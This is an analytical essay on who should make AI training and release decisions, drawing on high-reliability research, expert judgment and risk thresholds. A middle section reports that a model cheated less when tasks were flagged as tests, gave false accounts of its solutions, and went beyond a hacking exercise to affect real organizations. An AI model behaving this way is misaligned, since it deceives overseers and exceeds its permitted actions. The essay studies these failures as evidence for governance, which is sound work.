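1. High-reliability organizations have good reason to let whoever knows most take charge, because time is short, the people on the spot have the knowledge, everyone wants the same outcome, and quick feedback has shown who is skilled.
2. Decisions to train or release a model mostly lack these features.
3. A rule about who holds authority does not carry over to a setting where the reasons for it are missing.
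4. The record of high-reliability organizations therefore gives no reason to let experts make decisions to train or release a model.

Planned decisions mostly lack these features, but engineers do know some things that nobody else in the company knows, and colleagues do share some goals. The record therefore gives some reason for deference, though little.

The conclusion is also narrow. Evidence about deference to experts in emergencies has little bearing on who should make planned training and release decisions, but there could be other grounds for giving experts those decisions. Nor does the conclusion justify executives ignoring the people who tested the model, who are still the right people to ask about its safety even if they don't have the final say.

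### Consulting experts and obeying them

Rank is a poor guide to knowledge whether or not a decision is urgent, which seems to count against the claim that deference to expertise depends on a shortage of time. A vice-president who can't interpret the results of a hacking test at two in the morning probably can't interpret them unaided three weeks later, while the people who ran the test still can. Time pressure may have been only an incidental feature of the settings researchers studied.

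The objection is right about knowledge, but people can defer to an expert either by believing what the expert says or by letting the expert decide. On a flight deck the two are the same in practice, because the person who knows has no time to inform the person who would normally decide. Over three weeks, testers can write up their results, answer questions and bring in a colleague who disagrees. The people in authority can then learn what the testers know, so the company doesn't have to hand the decision to the testers.

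However, some knowledge is hard to pass on. A tester who has spent two months attacking a model's safeguards may have a sense of how close they are to breaking that no summary can convey, so executives will sometimes have to take the tester's word for it. They have good reason to believe the tester about the safeguards, but the decision to launch also depends on things the tester hasn't studied and on how much risk the company should impose on other people.

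A more serious problem is that executives can consult experts and then do what they had already planned. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, includes a story about a company whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for a more capable model. The other executives are unconcerned, and the outnumbered officer signs off. A hacker later uses the model to get further into a bank's network than anyone had before. When the officer asks to delay the next training run, the chief executive says things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, a more agreeable successor approves the run, and terrorists use the resulting model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

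The story is fiction, so it can't show how often consultation fails this way, but its account of the failure is believable. The officer lacked the power to hold the training run until somebody answered the warning, and having it might have been enough. The power to order a launch would have been useless in that situation.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) propose that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They also propose creating safety organizations that can delay or halt a deployment without being overruled by that chain. This would give experts much more than the right to be heard, but someone else would still make the decision to go ahead.

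### Slow decisions at a nuclear plant

High-reliability organizations make slow decisions too, so the research may have covered planned decisions all along. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is a good test because much of its work follows a schedule. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) reports on fieldwork there that began in the early fall of 1989. Over six months, the team spent more than 100 person-days watching the plant run and interviewing staff.

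Refueling a reactor is planned work that can last up to three months, and it raises the chance that workers receive high doses of radiation. Radiation protection staff who see a dangerous practice are supposed to stop the work until someone has resolved and documented the problem, and their decision cannot be appealed. Each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full operation, so an eight-hour halt that delayed the restart would cost roughly $800,000. One staff member conceded that calling a halt could be awkward.

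Here a specialist can overrule the schedule in slow, expensive work, but only to stop the work. La Porte and Thomas describe no power to order that refueling go ahead. The staff also do not have to decide how much radiation is acceptable, because federal rules had already set a limit of 5 rems (a unit of dose) per worker per year. They use their expertise to notice when the work is heading past that limit.

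They did not expect outsiders to take their word for it, either. A senior radiation protection manager described giving visiting federal inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and asking them to report any solution that wasn't working. La Porte and Thomas caution that this was one well-run plant and may not be representative.

Paul Schulman, a political scientist on the same field team, published his own study of the plant in 1993, *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability*. He described departments that kept renegotiating how to do the work. He saw value in what he called conceptual slack, in which people in one organization hold different theories about how its technology behaves and so have to argue before they act. A standing rule of deferring to the best expert would reduce that slack, because people who expect to defer have less reason to work out their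 own view.

Diablo Canyon therefore shows that research on high reliability is relevant to planned decisions. But the research supports something closer to bargaining, with specialists able to call a halt, than to letting the best-informed person decide. The officers who planned the next day's flying on the Navy's carriers worked in much the same way.

Timothy Vogus and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew a related distinction in *Organizational Mindfulness and Mindful Organizing* (2012). In their terms, senior leaders use strategy and structure to build organizational mindfulness, a lasting ability to notice and respond to threats. Mindful organizing is the daily work that front-line staff do together, such as discussing what might fail and finding out who can deal with it. It is fragile, and people have to keep renewing it. Vogus and Sutcliffe argue that organizations need both, with middle managers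 connecting the two.

Deference to expertise applies mainly to front-line work, while the decision to release a model is part of leaders' work. Leaders have to make sure that bad news reaches them and that they act on it. That duty is demanding, but it is different from handing over the decision.

### An engineering critique of the theory

Some engineers doubt that the findings apply even to the daily operation of complex technology. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) first question the definition of high reliability. Roberts had proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous organization still in business would pass that test. Dulac, Marais and Leveson would rather compare accident rates for a given activity over the same period,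 and they say the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

They also argue that the celebrated cases are simpler than they look. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its planes or send them elsewhere. Perrow's theory is about systems without such slack, so the safety of these systems is consistent with it.

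Their contrasting case is the space shuttle. Engineers had known for two decades that foam came off its external tank during launch, and they still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, and at any time it had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved. La Porte and Consolini had described organizations with nearly full technical knowledge of their work. NASA could not wait for that level of knowledge before launching, a difficulty that Schulman and Arjen Boin also stress. AI developers are in NASA's position, or a worse one, since they can't even list everything a new model can do.

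Dulac and colleagues point out that a peacetime aircraft carrier exists largely to train, so safety seldom conflicts with its mission. Most organizations exist to do something else and have to decide how much risk is acceptable in doing it. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific". Engineers can inform the answer but can't supply it, because it also involves ethics and politics. This point about goals is the part of the critique that bears most directly on releasing a model.

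They probably exaggerate the harmony aboard ship, given how hard the carriers' officers bargained over each day's plan. They also give little evidence for the claim that combat erodes reliability. They found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, and one of their two examples is the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, a cruiser rather than a carrier.

Dulac and colleagues come closest to the question of who should decide when they discuss decentralized authority. They accept the lowest-ranking sailor's power to abort a landing, but note that it works in only one direction and that both the action and the conditions for taking it are fairly simple. They find decisions that are not urgent more interesting. La Porte and Consolini had reported that people of every rank in these organizations learn to own a problem until they solve it or someone who can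 solve it takes over. Dulac and colleagues say this works only where one person's fix is unlikely to upset someone else's work.

Their example of the danger is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen traced the accident to choices about the ship's design, the harbor, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation, made by people who did not know how their choices would combine. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the bottom-up decision-making recommended for high-reliability organizations has already led to major accidents.

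Zeebrugge better supports a different conclusion, that somebody has to put scattered knowledge together. Nobody there had set rank aside in favor of a front-line expert, and managers in separate departments could make the same mistake under a strict hierarchy. At an AI company, the safeguards team might accept a weakness because it expects monitoring to catch abusers, while the monitoring team cuts its staff because it expects the safeguards to hold. The launch would then be dangerous even if each team were the best judge of its own work.

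The rest of the critique concerns habits other than deference. Dulac and colleagues consider formal hazard analysis more rigorous than the stories and simulations that these organizations learn from. They warn that backup parts can fail together, and they object to equating reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed although every part had worked correctly. Its legs produced a false touchdown signal when they unfolded, and the software shut down the engines as designed.

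They still write that carriers have a very strong safety culture, and that other organizations can and should copy many parts of it. An earlier article by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describes high-reliability theory as trusting front-line workers who know the technology to get around foolish rules, especially during a crisis. The article is equally critical of Perrow for rating whole industries as dangerous when risk depends on how engineers design each system.

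The critique strengthens the charge that applying the principle to planned decisions is unsupported. If conditions on an aircraft carrier already differ too much from those in the shuttle program for the principle to carry over, they differ even more from those in which a company decides to release a model. The critique is much weaker evidence that deferring to experts makes accidents more likely.

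### Other reasons to give experts authority

Even if the justification drawn from aircraft carriers doesn't apply to planned decisions, companies might have another reason to let experts decide. The most appealing one is that executives face commercial pressure because they answer for revenue, while engineers who work close to a hazard may be less willing to take risks with it.

The people who know most about a new model have usually built it, and they may be proud of it, own shares in the company and want to see it launched. Barkett and colleagues note that people learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so this expertise accumulates inside the companies that develop them. A rule of deferring to whoever knows most could therefore leave developers to certify their own products.

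Something similar happened with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose certification was a planned decision. Boeing employees, acting as authorized representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. During development, Boeing expanded the power of a software system that pushed the aircraft's nose down and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor data set off the system on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both crashed. This is some evidence for the charge of bad advice, since the agency had relied on the people who knew the aircraft best.

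But FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. The agency deferred too much to Boeing's experts and too little to its own, and under a rule of deferring to expertise it would still have had to decide which group to believe. The FAA engineers may have known less about the aircraft than Boeing did, but they had less reason to want it approved. If commercial pressure is the worry, independence matters at least as much as knowledge, and the remedy is to give the power to stop a launch to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on it.

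Another possible justification is habit. Experts whose bosses repeatedly overrule them may stop speaking up, even in an emergency. This is plausible, and it is a good reason to answer experts properly. It is a weaker reason to let them decide, because carrier crews switch between obeying rank and deferring to skill many times a day, apparently without losing the ability to do either.

Finally, experts might make better decisions than executives. That could be true of some decisions, but showing it would take research on when expert judgment is reliable, not studies of flight decks. The third step of the argument therefore holds as a default. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to planned decisions needs a new reason, and the available reasons mostly favor listening to experts or letting them call a halt.

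### How writers on AI use the principle

Writers on AI have drawn on this research for years, mostly for purposes other than launch decisions. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists the principle under its older name, underspecification of structures, meaning that team members make the decisions that match their expertise and anyone can halt operations. Dietterich is writing about organizations that use AI, such as in surgery or policing, and wants AI systems to model their own and their operators' expertise well enough to send each problem to the right person.

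For the planned decision of whether to deploy a system at all, Dietterich asks whether the surrounding organization could use it with high reliability, and he does not put an expert in charge. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used face recognition to find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of the alarms were false. Careful staff could check every alarm at such events, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed. Dietterich therefore doubts that any organization could make face recognition on body cameras safe.

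*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early report on existential risk, only suggests that someone might one day turn the theory into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends studying near misses, looking for new ways systems could fail and practicing for surprises, but it leaves out deference to expertise. It warns that these practices are "not a panacea" for the new risks of AI. It calls for a chief risk officer to carefully review decisions to train AI systems or expand their deployment, and for clarity about who is ultimately responsible for those decisions. It also puts the burden of proof on developers.

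More recent papers differ in how carefully they keep the original limit. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the theory to AI agents and confines deference to "critical situations". Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, starts from deference to expertise "in crises" but compares it to asking outside experts to criticize research. This changes the setting from an emergency to a slow review, but the change does little harm because the outsiders only give advice.

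Navaie's own procedure for a planned decision involves no deference. A committee decides whether research is too dangerous to publish in full. It includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside specialist. The members weigh five listed factors, such as who could misuse the work and whether redaction would help, and sign their decision. Anyone who contests it gets a second review by a committee with at least half new members.

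*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes an expert's objection effective. It says that a good safety culture allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it, but that the override holds only if the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. It adds that high-reliability organizations spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who is accountable for each decision. It also cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as part of a procedure.

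Kroll and colleagues would also dispute who counts as the expert. They object to relying on a small technical elite to decide what society should accept from the products that elite builds, and they want specialists in organizations and system safety to have a say. In their view, deferring to the engineers who know a model best would give too much weight to one kind of knowledge.

None of these works proposes that the person who knows most about a model should decide whether to train or release it. The category error, if that is the right name for it, is therefore mainly a risk for managers who know the slogan but not the research behind it.

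*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a 2022 LessWrong essay, doubts that the principle suits research companies for a more practical reason. The people best at designing AI may lack a security mindset, the habit of thinking about how an adversary or an unlikely event could turn a system against its makers. The essay presents tracking failures and auditing current practices as more promising. It also mentions a hospital program that reported serious safety events falling to zero over nine years, though its author finds the figure hard to believe. The program combined many changes, so even if the figure is accurate, it can't be used to determine what deference contributed.

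A comment under the essay goes further, saying that aviation usually treats deference to expertise as a failure. In many accidents, the captain was making a mistake and the rest of the crew were too timid to point it out. Strictly, those crews deferred to rank, which the principle warns against. But a captain is often also the most experienced pilot aboard, so the crew could easily have believed they were deferring to expertise. Modern cockpit training teaches junior pilots to speak up anyway. An AI company with a brilliant chief scientist needs the same habit, and before a release it has far more time than a cockpit crew to hear and check objections.

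## What experts can and cannot settle before a release

A company that has weeks to decide on a release can consult every expert it employs. How much it should rely on them depends on whether they have had a chance to become good at the particular judgment it needs. People who test AI models are usually good judges of what a model can do in a test. They have much less basis for judging whether it will cause a catastrophe after release, and even with a perfect estimate of that risk, the company would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

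### When expert judgment deserves trust

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that confident professionals are often wrong. Gary Klein (not the Klein of the trauma-unit study) studied people such as fire commanders, who often choose well under pressure without comparing options. After several years of examining their differences, the two found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the setting is regular enough for some cues to reliably indicate what will happen next, and the professional has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

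Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found that the nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs not yet described in the medical literature. Political experts making long-term forecasts do not meet the conditions. In Philip Tetlock's long-running study, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that this is because large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

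How confident experts feel is a poor guide to how accurate they are. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) retells his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. Hogarth's wicked example is a doctor of the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by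 feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease, and the new cases made his predictions look accurate.

### From the flight deck to a new model

A chief petty officer on an aircraft carrier works in a kind learning environment. The chief has watched a great many landings, all governed by the same physics, and has seen within seconds whether each one went well. If the chief thinks an approach looks wrong, a landing signal officer has good reason to listen.

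Someone who has to judge whether a new model could cause a catastrophe has no history of similar cases to learn from, because the model differs from every earlier one. A first year without a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. It is 99.9 percent likely if the true risk was 0.1 percent and 95 percent likely if it was 5 percent, so it hardly helps to tell a fairly safe model from a very dangerous one. An executive who has approved several models without a disaster may therefore have become more confident without learning much about the risk.

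The same person can also be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors may be good at judging what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A tester who attacks a model's safeguards learns within minutes whether an attack worked, and after a few hundred attempts may have a good sense of where the safeguards are weak. That skill doesn't extend to predicting how many criminals will try the same thing, or how much damage they will do if they succeed. Neither the tester nor the executive asking for advice can easily tell which questions the skill covers.

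Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case is abnormal as a mark of real expertise. This is a reason to trust an expert's doubts more than the same expert's reassurance. A tester who thinks a model's answers look odd is comparing them with hundreds of others, whereas calling the model safe means predicting events that nobody has experienced.

Their paper is about intuition, though, and a company with weeks to decide can rely on formal analysis instead. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better than professionals in 63 and worse in 8, and the rest showed no difference. But a formula needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and fairly stable conditions, and AI catastrophes provide none of these.

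Analysis can still improve a release decision in more modest ways, such as the premortem that Kahneman and Klein recommend. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This gives people a reason to mention doubts they have kept to themselves. The exercise produces a list of things to check, but not an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

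Companies can also make the environment a little kinder. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, an engineer's essay on Hogarth's idea, Brooker (2019) argues that "we must build kind systems". Before each release, an AI company could ask its testers to predict how soon somebody will publish a working jailbreak, and score their predictions. With a release every seven weeks or so, the company would soon learn whose judgment to trust about jailbreaks, though it would still have no record of anyone's judgment about catastrophes.

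### How well AI experts have predicted progress

The closest thing AI experts have to a track record is their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

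Some forecasts of AI progress were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given only a 7 percent chance of a solution at that level by the end of 2027. Other misses were smaller. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic output.

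These results favor experts, who did beat outsiders on their own subject. They are also a warning, since a company that underestimates its next model will probably prepare tests that are too easy for it. But the misses are less independent than they look, because one wrong assumption can throw off a dozen forecasts at once. Todd explains that early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so many of his own forecasts fell between the faster and slower trends. If progress had slowed instead, the cautious forecasters would have been more accurate than the others.

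Todd scored forecasts of ability, use and revenue, but not of harm. On the evidence so far, company leaders' high forecasts of what their models would do were roughly right, but that is little reason to believe them when they call a model safe. Leaders who are raising money have an interest in forecasting both high ability and low damage, and their forecasts of damage remain untested.

AI systems may soon take over some of this work. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Among the remaining challenges, he lists conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. "If we release this model, how likely is a disaster?" is one such question. It is especially hard to score because a company that holds a model back never learns what releasing it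 would have caused.

### Tests that models recognize

Before a release, experts rely mostly on tests, which are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. The evaluator METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June release, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The tasks were too easy to provide one, and Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

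METR (2026) assessed the later Mythos 5.2 in September and published the assessment in November. It was again uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A company that wanted a yes or no from its experts would have to ignore their careful hedges, which are probably the most informative part of what they say.

METR is outside Anthropic but works on terms that Anthropic partly set. Anthropic could review and edit the November summary before METR signed off. Anthropic also had a veto over an earlier METR review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect future reviews to have different terms. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know whether they would have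 seen a harsher review.

A newer problem is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models, which makes the model's behavior in the real world harder to predict. The company also looks for signs of suspicion inside the model, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) relays the results. In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge found that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

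This shows that good test results are weaker evidence than they used to be, but not that the model is hiding anything, since a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, worse or differently in some harmless way. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which of these happens or how large the effect is.

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when a line at the top of the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it.

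peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses a single added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. If the result holds up more widely, an obvious test could understate cheating about fivefold. The typhoid doctor's examinations caused the disease he was looking for, and an obvious test may cause the good behavior that testers hope to find.

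The same post describes how easily a knowledgeable person can be misled. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated on most of peralice's other tasks, and its explanations in the remaining cases were so plausible that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders were wrong. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had given false accounts of its solutions.

Some important feedback also arrives late. On August 4, eight weeks after the release of Mythos 5, the British government's AI Security Institute published a report on a hacking exercise with the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards in the public version.

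By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as "low" instead of "very low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Changing the rating was the right response to new evidence. The June release was not necessarily a mistake, since a low risk might still have been acceptable. But the company had to decide in June, when the experts were more confident than they were in September.

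### Deciding how much evidence is enough

Words like "low" hide a decision about how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid such decisions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

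Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide whether that is high enough. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

For a company, Jeffrey's division of labor is a good aim even if nobody can follow it perfectly. Executives should ask testers for a range of probabilities and the reasons behind it, rather than a verdict that the model is "safe". Such a verdict would combine an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is tolerable. Rudner's point about value judgments still applies to the estimate itself. Testers must decide when to stop looking for problems and whether a doubtful case counts as cheating, and they will probably choose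 differently if they worry more about missing a danger than about delaying a product.

Dulac and colleagues used Alvin Weinberg's word "trans-scientific" for questions about acceptable risk. Weinberg's essay, *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), used the word more broadly, for any question that people can put to science but that science can't answer. Some of his main examples were questions of fact. He calculated that researchers would need about eight billion mice to find out by direct experiment whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent. They would have to build about 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years to measure the chance of a very unlikely reactor accident.

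The probability of an AI catastrophe is trans-scientific in the same way. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk per release was below 0.1 percent, a company would need about 3,000 releases in a row without a disaster. At one release every seven weeks, that would take about 400 years, and the calculation assumes all the models are equally dangerous.

Experts therefore have to build their estimate indirectly, from several kinds of evidence. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behavior without the company noticing. It bases this on four narrower arguments, about earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the actual training and the company's alignment tests. Each argument supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat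 unlikely".

Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that recognizes tests could undermine more than one of these arguments at once, since Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models must also rest partly on tests. The report lists as one of its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### A formula for the risk threshold

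Even if everyone agreed on the probability, they could still disagree about the release. A simple formula shows why. Let p be the probability that the release ends in disaster, B the benefit if all goes well, and L the loss if it does not. Count holding the model back as zero. On average the release is then worth (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of serious harm above which a decision-maker will not go ahead.

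Two people who have read the same evidence can agree that p is 0.5 percent and still disagree about whether to release the model. Both set the benefit at 1. One thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, so this person would release the model. The other sets the loss at 999, which gives a threshold of 0.1 percent, and would hold the model back. Neither has made a mistake about the model. The table shows the average value of the release for each of them at three levels of risk.

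| Probability of disaster | Value if L is 99 | Value if L is 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +0.95: release | +0.50: release |
| 0.5% | +0.50: release | −4.00: hold |
| 2% | −1.00: hold | −19.00: hold |

Expert evidence can settle the matter only if it moves p below 0.1 percent or above 1 percent, where the two people agree on what to do. Experts are therefore most useful when a model is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous. With frontier models, the uncertainty about p could easily be wider than that range, in which case two people might agree on L and still disagree about the release.

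The formula treats the choice as now or never, which leaves out the possible gain from waiting for more tests. It also assumes that nothing happens if the company holds the model back, but a rival might release something similar. In that case, L should include only the extra harm from the company's own release. This correction can be fair, but every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, they may all release models that each would rather nobody released.

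Judging each release separately also leaves out the risk that builds up over many releases. A company that released a model every seven weeks for ten years would make about 74 releases. If each carried an independent 0.5 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 31 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it would be about 7 percent. People who would accept the risk of a single release might well object to the series.

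One objection to leaving the threshold to non-experts is that experts also know more about L. An epidemiologist can estimate better than a board member how many people an engineered virus might kill, and a security engineer knows how long a damaged power grid takes to repair. If one person chose 999 because they were wrong about how fast viruses spread, an expert could correct them and the disagreement might disappear.

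This is true of the factual part of L. But the people who know those facts are usually not the people who know the model, so the objection supports consulting more kinds of expert, not giving the decision to the model's engineers. The objection also doesn't apply to the other part of L, which is how heavily to weigh deaths against benefits such as faster medical research. A degree in epidemiology doesn't make someone's opinion about that more authoritative than anyone else's.

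Outsiders also bear much of the loss, which can distort the threshold even if everybody has the facts right. Suppose a company agrees that the total benefit would be 1 and the total loss 999, but expects to receive half of the benefit and suffer only a twentieth of the loss. If it counts only its own share, it compares a benefit of 0.5 with a loss of about 50, so its threshold is just under 1 percent. It would therefore release the model at a risk of 0.5 percent, as would the person who thought the loss was 99. An engineer with a salary and shares in the company is in a similar position.

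Outsiders also receive much of the benefit, so they don't have an automatic right to stop a release. A patient waiting for a drug might accept more risk than the engineers would. Someone who answers to those outsiders should therefore have a say in the risk threshold, much as federal rules set the radiation limit at Diablo Canyon.

### Matching the procedure to the disagreement

James Thompson and Arthur Tuden's *Strategies, Structures, and Processes of Organizational Decision* (1959) offers a way to choose who should decide. The choice depends on whether the people involved agree about causes, meaning what each option would lead to, and about goals, meaning which outcomes they prefer. Each combination of agreement and disagreement calls for a different procedure.

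| | Agreement about goals | Disagreement about goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreement about causes** | Computation: specialists work out the answer | Compromise: representatives of each side bargain |
| **Disagreement about causes** | Expert judgment: a group of qualified people weighs the evidence and votes | Inspiration: someone offers a new vision that others are willing to follow |

A typical flight-deck hazard falls under computation, because everyone wants the aircraft back safely and knows that a loose bolt can damage an engine. The sailor who sees the bolt doesn't need to weigh anything, which is partly why the Navy can trust a recruit to call a halt. A less familiar problem, such as a strange vibration in the arresting gear, calls for expert judgment, since people still share the goal but may disagree about the cause. Even then, Thompson and Tuden had in mind a group of equals deciding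 by majority, whereas deference to expertise would give the decision to the one person who knows most.

The decision to release a frontier model seems to belong under inspiration, because people disagree about both how dangerous the model is and how much danger is acceptable. Decision by inspiration tends to favor charismatic leaders, and there are several at AI companies. This is worrying because a leader can end an argument among employees by offering a vision, without making the model any safer.

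Experts can settle only some of the questions in a release decision. Whether a known jailbreak still works is a matter of computation, since anyone with access can try it. Whether a model could help someone produce a biological weapon calls for expert judgment. In its September system card, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The strictness of the public model's safeguards is closer to a compromise. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for more protection, knowing it would block some harmless requests and annoy some legitimate users.

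After a company has dealt with these parts separately, it still has to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe is low enough. People at AI companies share a broad goal here, since none of them wants a pandemic. They disagree when avoiding a small chance of one means giving up something valuable, as in the example with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent. So the claim that people dispute a release on both counts is right about this last and most important part of the decision, but exaggerated about the rest.

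A decision's place in the table also depends on whose beliefs the company counts, because Thompson and Tuden classify decisions by what people believe, whether or not those beliefs are correct. If a company hires people who share its view of AI, its staff may agree about both causes and goals. Under the table, the company would then decide by computation, even if half the country opposed the decision. Consulting outsiders can turn an apparently technical question into a political one by revealing disagreement that already existed. If a legislature or regulator had set an acceptable level of risk, people would still dispute whether a given model met it, but that would be a disagreement about causes, which Thompson and Tuden would give to a panel of experts.

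## When experts' doubts were set aside: Challenger, Columbia and a 2025 ChatGPT update

Experts can't settle how much risk an organization should accept, but that is a poor reason to ignore them when they think something is wrong. In the Challenger and Columbia disasters, which together killed fourteen people, and in OpenAI's 2025 ChatGPT update, people who knew the technology well had doubts and there was time to look into them, but managers went ahead anyway.

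These cases are the best evidence that experts' judgment should carry great weight in planned decisions as well as in emergencies. Whether they also show that experts should make the decisions depends on what the experts wanted, which differed in each case.

### Challenger: the night before the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings.

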